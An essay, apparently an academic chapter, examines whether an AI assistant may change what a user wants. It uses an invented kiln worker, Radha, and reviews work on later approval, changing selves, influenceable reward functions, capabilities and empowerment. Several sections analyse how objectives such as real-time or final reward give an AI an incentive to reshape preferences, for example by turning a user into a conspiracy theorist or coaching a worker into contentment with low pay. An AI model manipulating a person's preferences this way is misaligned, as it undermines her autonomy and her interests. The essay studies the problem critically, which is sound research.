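An assistant that can't reliably predict what a user would want under better conditions could change something and let her judge the result. Vasanti once thought her husband's violence was something women had to put up with, but she later held firm views about her bodily integrity. The government programme made the women of the desert village discontented, but they were glad of what followed. These cases suggest a test under which an AI may change what a person wants if she will be glad of it afterwards. Because the approval would be her own, it might supply the authority the AI lacked when it acted.

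People often make choices about their own lives by asking what they would later be glad to have done. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a choice between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and one that pays less but leaves time for a family. Someone who realizes that she would be glad to have taken the second job seems to have good grounds for concluding that she should take it.

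A person who changes her own life needs nobody's permission, but someone who changes another person's life usually does. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, reports VanDeVeer's complaint that it is "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could give up a right that a person held earlier. Chwang defends subsequent consent but thinks that equating it with gratitude is a poor strategy. A woman who is being beaten may be grateful that her sister found out by reading her letters, and still think that her sister had no right to read them.

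### "You'll be glad I did it"

*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines whether later approval can justify the decisions parents make for young children, whose values those decisions help to form. In its simplest form, the argument that it can is that if a parent can predict that the child will be "glad" of something, the parent may do it. By "glad", Howard means that the child, looking back, prefers what happened to the alternative. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this argument, describing parental paternalism as a wager that children will come to see the wisdom of the restrictions.

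Howard first improves the argument by requiring that the child's later attitude be reasonable, well informed, and an endorsement, which is more than acceptance. If a father gambles his daughter's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, she may happily accept the money without thinking he was right to gamble. This version of the argument is attractive because it fits ordinary practices such as piano lessons, and because it relies on the child's own attitudes when adults disagree about what is good for her.

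Accepting later approval as a justification also permits too much. Howard retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. He blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this approval, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was entitled to break the boy's legs.

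One explanation for why later approval might not justify changing what someone wants is that the change produced the approval. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock treatment to make a patient abandon a philosophical belief, and the patient later endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought the patient's endorsement was irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. Howard thinks this dismisses the endorsement too quickly, because all values have causes and education changes children's values too. A man whose parents made him practise the piano can explain what he loves about music without mentioning the lessons.

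Howard argues that the mistake is to consider only one option. Suppose a hearing mother is deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants. If she refuses, he may grow up valuing Deaf culture and be glad she did, but he may also be glad if she agrees. His approval can't decide the matter, because she can expect it either way. The clown's son would also be glad either way, but his gladness would be less trustworthy if his legs were broken. He would then have far fewer options, so it might be sour grapes in Elster's sense. Gladness at having sound legs would raise no such suspicion, so the comparison favours not breaking them.

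Howard therefore proposes predicting the person's attitude under every relevant option. The case for acting is clearest when she would reasonably be glad of the action and would reasonably have regretted its omission. Vasanti fits this well, since she already wanted the violence to stop while she was living with it. But the more completely someone has adapted, the less she will regret that nobody intervened. Jayamma doesn't fit, because she would probably have gone on accepting her wages without regret if nobody had mentioned equal pay.

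To apply to Jayamma, Howard's method would have to work as it does for the clown, by treating her contentment as the less trustworthy of two favourable attitudes. That would be a reason to listen to what she would say after receiving equal pay. But Howard deliberately sets aside whether the person deciding has the authority to decide. Parents normally have that authority, but an assistant does not have it over a grown woman. It would be safer for the assistant to tell her what other women thought after they had changed jobs or left a husband, and let her predict how she would feel. Howard argues in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* that people can rationally and authentically consider predicted regret in their own decisions.

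### Three futures for a kiln worker

Later approval can favour the wrong change, as this invented example shows. Radha works at a kiln for low pay. Her assistant can leave things as they are, persuade her to train for skilled work, or coach her until she is thoroughly content with her job. The first column below gives each option's value by her present preferences, and the second gives its value by the preferences she would have afterwards.

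| Option | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the job | 6 | 6 |
| Train for skilled work | 4 | 8 |
| Receive coaching in contentment | 6 | 9 |

Radha's present preferences count against training, which sounds tiring and unlike her. If the assistant goes by later approval, training scores 8 and keeping the job scores 6, but coaching scores higher than both. A cautious designer might also require that neither the present Radha nor the later one end up worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. This rule excludes training, which lowers the present Radha's score by 2 points, but allows coaching, which leaves her score unchanged and raises the later Radha's by 3.

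In the earlier toy model of aspiration, the assistant kept a woman's hopes low by matching them. Coaching goes further because it makes her more satisfied with the same low wages.

### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a committee made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of them all. She uses her current beliefs about what will happen, and values each possible outcome by a weighted average of what her different selves would think of it:

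*U*(outcome) = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ

Here *U*ᵢ is the value that the self at time *i* gives the outcome, and the weights α add up to 1.

Pettigrew rejects "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning because it leaves out what the person values now and compares later attitudes in the wrong way. Suppose a café offers two menus, each with a pill followed by a dessert. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and chocolate ice cream even more, but you are served the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and you are served the chocolate. You will wish you had the other dessert if you choose the first menu and be glad you don't if you choose the second, but the first is plainly better because you will love what you eat. Pettigrew would instead compare how much each later self values the life she actually gets.

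That is the comparison in the second column of Radha's table, where coaching comes out best. If we leave out her past selves and give her later self a weight of *v*, keeping the job is worth 6, training 4 + 4*v*, and coaching 6 + 3*v*. Training beats keeping the job once *v* exceeds one half, but coaching beats training at every value of *v*.

Pettigrew calls a danger of this kind the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman can either work to make her society less oppressive or learn to value it as it is. Her past and present selves rate life under the existing oppression at 2, but her future self would rate it at 9 if she learned to value it. All three selves would rate life in the reformed society at 4. If the three selves count equally, adjusting her values scores (2 + 2 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3, and reform scores 4, so on this method she should adjust her values. Pettigrew finds such advice unpalatable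 in many cases and monstrous in some.

His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are far from the present self's. This discourages people from selling out, but it doesn't reliably help Radha. The coached Radha likes the same life a little more, while the trained Radha wants a different one, so on many measures the coached Radha is closer to her present self. Training would win only if the trained self had much more weight than the coached self. For example, if the coached self had a weight of 0.1, coaching would be worth 6.3, and training would beat it only if the trained self had a weight above 0.575.

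Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that rationality puts almost no limits on the weights, so the theory gives limited guidance. Pettigrew's character Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that in retirement he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he gives more weight to his present values, he will choose charity, which seems right. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should buy the portraits. Burri suggests that one could reasonably give more weight to morally better preferences, and notes that Pettigrew's theory allows this. Pettigrew considers giving no weight at all to a future self who has come to value oppression.

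Either addition could exclude the coached Radha, but only if someone judged that her contentment was morally worse than the trained Radha's ambition, or that it amounted to valuing oppression. The weights would then depend on the outside standard that her later approval was supposed to replace.

### What could rule coaching out?

Coaching is easiest to object to when it is secret. If it works only while Radha doesn't notice it, it fails Colburn's test for covert influence. But Radha might openly agree to write down three good things about the kiln each evening, knowing that the aim is to make her like it more. Elster would call this character planning, so Howard's suspicion of later approval, which follows his account of sour grapes, wouldn't clearly apply either.

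Another objection is that Radha should decide for herself who she becomes. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has proposed such a right over choices that may transform a person, and grounds it in the value of "autonomous self-making". *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that he gives little independent argument for it. Even if the right exists, it protects Radha from both uninvited coaching and uninvited pressure to train. It also gives no reason to refuse her the coaching if she asks for it, and someone who sees no prospect of better pay might well ask for help minding her current pay less.

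A more promising objection is that the trained Radha's approval is better informed, because she has tried both kinds of work and the coached Radha has tried only one. She does seem to have better evidence. But the objection is a version of the appeal to idealized preference, and it has the same problem, because training changes what she values as well as what she knows.

We can't rule out coaching Radha from the ratings alone, because an entirely different case could have the same ratings. Suppose another woman finds her work dreary because she is depressed. She rates carrying on at 6 now and 6 later, retraining at 4 and 8, and treatment for depression at 6 and 9. Treatment seems an excellent idea. If coaching Radha seems sinister and treating this woman doesn't, the reason must be something other than the ratings, such as the belief that Radha's wages are unfair and that she shouldn't be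 helped to stop noticing.

### When the AI can move the preferences that judge it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar point mathematically. They begin with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each change. The AI looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total score. In their version, a "dynamic reward" Markov decision process, the reward function can change too. It has five parts:

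⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

*S* is the set of possible states of the world and *A* the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. *R*θ gives the score she would assign to events in cognitive state θ. The transition function, *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), gives the probability that the world and the person will next be in states *s*ₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given their current states and the AI's action. The AI's action can therefore change the standard she will use to score its later actions.

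In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once the AI has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further round at +100. If the AI adds up his scores as they come in, the total is −100 after the first round, zero after the second and positive from the third on. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", because no policy is best according to every version of Bob the AI could produce. They also show that the same mathematics fits a different story in which the influence seems desirable. The formal structure alone may therefore not determine which version of Bob the AI should listen to.

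They define an AI as influencing someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The AI has an incentive to influence them if every policy that best meets its objective does so. They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluations count. The table applies these objectives to Radha, assuming that her preferences would stay the same if the assistant did nothing. For the real-time objective, it adds the two columns of her figures, treating them as successive stages.

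| Objective | Preferences that judge the outcome | What the AI would do for Radha |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Coach her (15, against 12 for the other options) |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Coach her |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Coach her or leave her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Coach her or leave her alone |
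| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the next step only | Coach her or leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Whatever the chosen preferences favour |
| ParetoUD | All those the AI could lead her to have | Depends on what the trained Radha thinks of coaching |

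Real-time reward resembles the objective of recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time. It can give an AI an incentive to influence what people want, because making someone easier to please can raise every later score. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, the AI always has an incentive to cause the change if doing so raises the long-run average score and the AI plans far enough ahead.

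Under final reward, the AI's objective is the person's later approval. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. Final reward gives no weight to the preferences a person started with, so even an AI that plans only one step ahead would convert Bob.

Using initial reward removes the direct benefit of changing what someone wants, but it can lock them into their old preferences. If a therapy chatbot learned its patient Charlie's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. Using initial reward can also lead an AI to change what people want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that optimized for his initial preferences would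 make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

The natural shifts objective lets preferences develop as they would have anyway, and so avoids some of this lock-in. But it doesn't help people improve on that development, and it can still make Derek a poet, since his ambition arose naturally. Constrained real-time reward rules out any departure from the natural course, which in most of the examples leaves doing nothing as the only policy.

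A myopic AI, which looks only one step ahead, can't plan to benefit from changing someone, but it may still change them by accident. For example, clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust later, and a myopic AI ignores that later effect. It is also less capable, because much useful help takes several steps.

Privileged reward includes idealized preferences, such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, so the designer again has to make a moral judgment about which preferences to use. Satisfying even the right preferences can have the odd effect of turning the person into someone who no longer holds them, as happened with Derek.

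Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD to permit good influence without defining it. An action plan is acceptable only if every self the AI could bring about considers it at least as good as inaction. The AI then picks an acceptable plan that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This is stricter than the earlier rule, which allowed coaching, because it also consults the trained Radha about coaching. Suppose the trained Radha would rate keeping the old job at 3 and being coached to love it at 2, because a coached Radha would never have looked for anything better. Coaching is then unacceptable. Training is unacceptable too, because the present Radha rates it below keeping the job, so the assistant is left with inaction.

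The protection also depends on what the assistant can offer. ParetoUD counts only selves that some policy could produce. If the developer removes the training option, no policy can produce the trained Radha, so her objection no longer counts. Coaching then passes the test as long as the coached Radha is glad of it. So an AI with fewer good options to offer would be freer to make people content without them.

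So under seven of the eight objectives, an AI would never choose to train Radha, and under the eighth it would do so only if the designer had already decided that the trained Radha's preferences are the right ones. The figures in Radha's example are invented, but Carroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own examples. They expect that designers will have to either accept an AI so cautious that it often does nothing or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

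In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once her preferences change. They propose aligning it instead with the ideal of a good assistant, under standards that everyone affected has negotiated. This is closer to how we judge a doctor or a teacher. But people would still have to agree on what a good assistant does for a woman who is underpaid and doesn't mind.

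### Conditions on how preferences change

The month-long ChatGPT experiment by Shi and colleagues has since given some evidence that conversation with an AI can change preferences. Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' model in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026. They argue that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should regulate how it does. Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences, and separates what the AI does from how its designers present it. It also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and commitments of identity, to abstract values.

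The AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five conditions:

1. **Inner coherence.** Conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, must stay below a set limit.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** Judging by the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
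4. **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it must preserve or expand her ability to shape her own future.

The coherence standard covers little of what is good for a person beyond whether their wants fit together, and coaching would probably make Radha's wants more coherent. The hungry wife's wants already fit together, so she meets the standard too. Reflective endorsement is later approval at a specified time. Kanwal and Tran use it as one limit among several, which is wiser than using it as the goal, but Radha would easily meet it after coaching.

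Bounded influence limits change in any direction. It caps Δ(*t*), the distance between Radha's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline, and it also caps the sum of Δ(*t*) over time. A crude measure of this distance is how far Radha's rating of the option she takes has moved. Coaching moves it by 3 points and training by 4, so a limit of 3.5 would allow the coaching and forbid the training. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. Choosing a tutor assumes that some changes are worth making, so the rule is less neutral than it looks.

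Epistemic integrity brings in a standard from outside the person, but it concerns only factual accuracy. Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreement. The standard would prevent a coach from telling Radha that skilled workers earn no more than she does, but not from telling her the true figures and then helping her not to care about the difference.

Empowerment is the condition most likely to rule out coaching, since training would give Radha more control over what happens next, while coaching might make her less inclined to consider other lives. Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect which futures she can reach. Measuring this control doesn't show that it is good for her, so a designer who expands it is relying on a view about flourishing, much as Nussbaum did when she listed control over one's environment. The condition also applies mainly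 when the AI is unsure what someone wants. If Radha has said for years that she is content, and has acted accordingly, an assistant that is confident about what she wants may have little reason to apply it.

Kanwal and Tran are open about using an outside standard. They define the well-being an AI should improve to include "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention, though useful against manipulation, is insufficient when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, they say, intervention may be needed to preserve her agency. Radha's case could be one of these, but before an assistant could treat it as one, somebody would have to decide that her low pay was discrimination and not just part of a job she had come to like.

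## Can an AI widen people's options and leave the choice to them?

An assistant that isn't sure what to make of Radha's contentment could work on her circumstances instead. It could find out which workshops train women, how she would get there, and who would look after her children, then leave the decision to her and accept a no.

Nussbaum and Sen gave governments similar advice when they made capability the political goal. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's view that people may or may not exercise such a freedom, because "the choice is theirs". But a college that admits women is not a real option for a woman who can't pay the bus fare or whose father won't let her go, so giving her that option may take money, transport or a change in the law.

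### London and Heidari's model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turned the capability approach into a mathematical model of when an AI system benefits someone. They hoped the model would give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary, and don't currently intend it to be programmed into a machine.

The model starts with a person's resources, *x*, such as money, housing and information. It adds her characteristics, *c*, such as good eyesight or being able to read, and the conditions of her society, *s*, such as its roads and customs. What she does with all this is a "pattern of use", *f*. Together they produce a list of functionings, *b*:

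*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

To read library books, for example, a woman needs a library within reach, the ability to read, and a society that lets her go there. She also has to borrow the books. Since *b* covers all her functionings at once, we can think of it as a possible life. *Q* is the set of all the lives she could lead by choosing among the resources open to her and the ways of using them.

Some of the lives in *Q* may be terrible, so London and Heidari set a minimum level, θ, for each fundamental capability, using Nussbaum's ten capabilities as their example. *Q*\* contains only the lives in *Q* that reach every minimum. In their view, everyone is entitled to at least one such life, because people who disagree about how to live still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan.

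*v* represents what the woman wants. It rates each life separately on each goal in her well-informed, considered life plan, so nobody has to convert family and career into a single score. *M*(*Q*, *v*) is the set of her best achievable lives. A life belongs to *M* unless some other life in *Q* is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. London and Heidari distinguish *v* from *u*, her everyday or passing preferences, such as the wish to send a regrettable text when drunk.

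An interaction with an AI is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. If *Q*\* contained at least one life beforehand, it still contains one afterwards.
2. For every life that was in *M* beforehand, she can still lead one that is at least as good for each of her goals.

To benefit someone, an AI has to do more than avoid these harms. Almost any new option is a benefit in a weak sense, as when a voice-controlled speaker lets someone play music without finding her phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves *Q*\*, by letting her reach higher levels of the fundamental capabilities, or *M*, by making possible a life that is better by her own goals.

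### Radha's possible lives

Suppose three functionings matter in Radha's case: eating well, working on equal terms with men, and spending time at home with her family. The table gives each an invented score from 0 to 10, with a minimum of 4. Radha's *v* gives weight to food and time at home but none to working on equal terms.

| Possible life | Eating well | Equal terms | Time at home | Reaches every minimum |
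|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present kiln job | 5 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Piecework at home | 3 | 2 | 9 | No |
| Job at a distant cooperative | 5 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Present job with equal pay | 7 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

At first only the kiln job and the piecework are open to her. *Q*\* is empty, because neither offers her anything close to equal terms. *M* contains both, since she eats better with the kiln job and sees more of her family with the piecework.

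Then the assistant finds the cooperative. *Q*\* now contains a life, so Radha has gained something she was entitled to all along. The formula for a meaningful benefit, read literally, doesn't count this gain, because it compares the new lives with those already in *Q*\* and she had none. But London and Heidari clearly mean to include it, since they say the most significant benefits raise people above a minimum they couldn't reach before. *M*, however, hasn't changed. By Radha's own goals, the cooperative is no better than her present job for food and worse for time at home, so she will presumably turn it down.

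Equal pay at her current kiln would improve both *Q*\* and *M*, because she could buy more food. An assistant that helped her get equal pay would benefit her in both senses, even if she did not care about equality itself.

Radha's lack of interest in equal terms starts to harm her when options disappear. Suppose she has won equal pay, and her assistant stops telling her about vacancies at the cooperative. Since the model treats information as a resource, this can remove the cooperative from *Q*. Neither condition forbids this, because her present job keeps *Q*\* from being empty and the cooperative was never in *M*. A neighbour with the same four lives to choose from cares about equal terms as well as food and time at home. The cooperative is in her *M* because it scores 7 for equal terms and the kiln scores 6, so the second condition protects it. The two women would lose the same opportunity,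 but the loss would violate the model's conditions only for the neighbour, who had learned to want it.

The second condition also protects the piecework, which would leave Radha underfed, because nothing else gives her as much time at home. London and Heidari regard this as a strength of their model. Some people knowingly choose to fall below a minimum, for instance by working very long hours at a job they love, and respect for their plans counts against forcing them to stop. London and Heidari contrast these people with those who have no better choice. But this contrast depends on a person's options when she chooses. Burchardt would also ask what options she had when she formed her goals, and Radha formed hers when *Q*\* was empty.

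In a footnote, London and Heidari say that they treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in it to later work. They could reply that an adapted want isn't part of *v*, because *v* is well informed and considered. That would exclude Mina's lack of interest in promotion, which rests partly on a false belief about her firm, but not the hungry wife's plan to eat last, if she knows the facts, has thought about them and still wants to do it. To exclude her plan, they would have to say more about what counts as well considered, and would then face the same difficulties as the defenders of idealized preferences.

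### When the model allows overruling someone

London and Heidari do allow some paternalism. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she boards the downtown train, and the other pulls her off. They hold that such interference is justified if it meets four conditions:

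1. The person interfering knows what the other would choose if she could make a well-informed, considered choice by her own goals and values.
2. The other doesn't know some fact that would lead her to choose it.
3. There is no way to tell her in the circumstances.
4. The burdens of the interference don't outweigh the risk of letting her miss out.

These conditions would rarely allow an assistant to overrule Radha. A chatbot can nearly always tell its user what she doesn't know, so it would usually fail the third condition. The conditions also take *v* as their standard, so they never justify giving her equal terms for a reason she doesn't already accept. London and Heidari think AI systems should interfere as little as possible, because the systems will often misjudge what a person values.

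### Rewarding an assistant for a person's influence

Some computer scientists have tried to do without *v* altogether. An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants could still increase her influence over what happens next. Researchers call this influence "empowerment", following a definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

𝔈(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the person's present situation, *A* is what she does and *S*′ is the situation that results. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer learns about the outcome from knowing her action. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If she has four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

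*AvE* (2020) used this idea to train assistants that clear a path for a person instead of carrying her to a goal. They did no better than an assistant that knew the goal, but they could help when nobody could easily infer it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extended the approach to more complicated settings, including a cooperative cooking game. It did so by measuring "effective empowerment", which is the influence a person's actions have when she behaves as she currently does:

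ℰ = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ *I*(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)]

In this formula *a*ₜ is her action at time *t*, *s*⁺ is a later situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives the distant future less weight.

The change makes the measure easier to compute, but it matters for someone with adapted wants. Suppose Radha could go to either the kiln or the cooperative each morning and always goes to the kiln. By the original definition, the cooperative raises her empowerment from 0 to 1 bit because she could go there. Her effective empowerment stays at 0 because her actions never vary. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment has no reason to find her the cooperative job unless it expects her to take it sometimes.

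Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest computer code. They trained a model to complete only code that another model could easily predict, and to stop where the programmer was likely to have a real decision to make. With a simulated programmer, this raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant. Eighteen people also compared the new assistant with an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.1%, while the ordinary one made 333, of which they accepted 6.2%.

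This is a sensible way to help someone write code. But Ellis and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could take other actions automatically when it infers that the user would predictably take them. If Radha signs on at the same kiln every season, renewing her contract is predictable, so the assistant would do it for her and save her attention for questions that look more open. Yet the renewal may be an important decision that looks routine only because she has adapted to her circumstances.

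### Which kinds of influence count

Empowerment also doesn't distinguish important from trivial influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximizes empowerment may reject an interface that would let a person achieve every goal she might have, and choose one that gives her great influence over things irrelevant to all of those goals.

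Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, when they trained software agents to increase their own empowerment. In the survival game Crafter, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night when enemies appeared. But the researchers counted only the agents' influence over the items they carried. They left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over health would include the ability to make it worse. The choice was reasonable, but it required the researchers to decide which kinds of control were worth having.

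Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, developed a measure that is closer to Sen's idea of capability. For each goal *g* that a person might conceivably have, they ask how likely she would be to achieve it if she tried. That probability, reduced for any delay, is *C*(*g*), and her power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The sum covers all possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1 (they suggest 2). A person who could achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power.

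This measure avoids the problems with *v* and effective empowerment. Radha's power rises when equal pay becomes achievable, whether or not she wants it, because *C* depends on what would happen if she tried to get it. The measure also discourages an assistant from overwhelming her with options. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably people pick the option that suits their goal. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six.

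But this measure of power counts all possible goals equally. Suppose Radha can already achieve four goals with certainty, which gives her 2 bits of power. Making equal pay achievable would raise this to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the list of goals also included drinking each of four new kinds of tea, stocking the teas would instead raise it to 3 bits. An assistant that tried to maximize her power, and could do only one of these things, would therefore stock the teas rather than make equal pay achievable.

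The exponent can also work against someone with few prospects. Suppose Radha has an 80% chance of keeping her job and a 20% chance of getting equal pay, in each case if she tries. With ζ at 2, the squares of these chances add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Adding ten percentage points to her chance of keeping the job raises the sum to 0.85, but adding them to her chance of equal pay raises it only to 0.73. Heitzig and Potham want reliable options to count for more because someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That is plausible, but here it leads the assistant to help Radha keep her job rather than get equal pay. Their method of combining different people's power does, however, favour the least powerful.

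A designer could fix the tea problem by listing only goals that matter. Heitzig and Potham would rather take the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. But someone still has to decide how finely to divide the goals, such as whether four teas count as four goals or one. The choice of measure also matters in practice. In simulations of random environments by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment and capability-based power were correlated, but the two measures ranked the same situation highest only about half the time.

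Widening one person's options can also narrow someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one of two simulated people who shared a small grid with movable boxes. The other person lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. Families are far more complicated than these grids, but an assistant that gave Radha's husband more control over the household's money could easily reduce hers.

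### Options that nobody takes

Radha turned down the cooperative, and people with adapted wants may turn down many of the options someone secures for them. In her LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns explains that a person may have a capability but believe she lacks it or shouldn't use it. Her refusal may then owe more to past deprivation than to free choice, as with Burchardt's school leavers. If this happens often, offering people more options and respecting their answers will be least helpful to those whose wants have adapted the most.

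Several field studies bear on this objection, although none involved AI. In 1993 India began to reserve the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), by Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues, compared villages that had reserved the post for two election cycles with villages that had never done so. It drew on 8,453 surveys of parents and of adolescents aged 11 to 15 in 495 villages. In the villages that had reserved the post, the gap between aspirations for boys and for girls was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gender gap in education had disappeared there, and girls spent less time on housework.

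The researchers found no sign that young women's job opportunities had changed, so they attributed most of the effect to the leaders' example. If they are right, many girls could have stayed in school longer all along, and the leaders' example changed what the girls and their parents hoped for.

In *The Future in Mind* (2014), Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon and colleagues tested the effect of examples more directly, in rural Ethiopia. They invited some households to watch short documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business without help from the government or charities. Other households watched an unrelated film. Six months later, the people who had seen the documentaries had higher aspirations, and their households had saved and borrowed more and enrolled more children in school. The documentaries came with no money or new schools, so these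 families too had been leaving options unused.

Television seems to have had a similar influence in India. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed women in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, as cable television arrived in 21 of them. In those 21, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons, and they reported more say in their own lives. Some of the effects were about as large as the difference associated with five extra years of education. The cable companies didn't choose villages at random, and some women may only have learned which answers sounded modern, as Baber suspects of surveys about wife-beating. But women also had fewer children after cable arrived, which is harder to explain as a change in what they told interviewers.

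These three studies support Robeyns's objection, since they suggest that people often leave an option unused until they see someone like themselves take it. They are less encouraging for an assistant meant to leave people's wants alone, because seeing others take the option worked by changing what people wanted.

An experiment by Jensen comes closer to testing the effect of wider options. In *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012), he had recruiters visit randomly chosen Indian villages for three years to help young women get outsourcing jobs. During that time, women in these villages were 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry or have a child than women in other villages, and more likely to take a job or continue their education. They also said they wanted fewer children and hoped to work for more of their lives.

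Some women used the new option, and women's wants changed as well. This supports the idea that people can revise low expectations once their conditions improve. However, the recruiters brought information and encouragement as well as jobs, so we don't know how much the jobs alone would have achieved. Most of the young women made the same decisions about marriage and children that they would have made anyway, and we can't tell from the averages whether adaptation was the reason.

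A more recent trial suggests that small details can determine whether people can really use an option. *On Her Own Account* (2021), by Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports what happened when the researchers arranged bank accounts for women in rural India. Some of the women also learned how to use the account and had their wages from public works paid into it instead of into their husbands' accounts. These women went on to do more paid work than women who had received only an account, and three years later they were more accepting of women having jobs. An assistant that only counted how many women had a bank account would have missed this difference.

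Examples can also fail when the option they show isn't available. If an assistant told Radha about women who had become skilled workers, but no workshop near her would take her on, it might raise her hopes only briefly. The hope of a better house seems to have faded in a similar way in the slums that Galiani and colleagues studied.

### Who chooses the options?

Radha's assistant can't look for every option she lacks. It could spend an hour finding her a job at the cooperative, a cheaper phone contract, a choir or a better recipe for lentils, so it needs some way to decide which to look for first.

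If the assistant goes by Radha's considered plan, it will find the phone contract and the recipe and skip the cooperative, which she doesn't want to join. If it goes by the number of options, it will buy tea. It could ask what other women in her position look for, but their wants may have adapted to the same kilns. The assistant needs some reason to think that working on equal terms matters whether or not Radha wants it before it can put the cooperative first. London and Heidari's minimum levels supply such a reason, but they are an outside standard. Jensen's recruiters also relied on a judgment of this kind, that young women needed job offers more than introductions to husbands.

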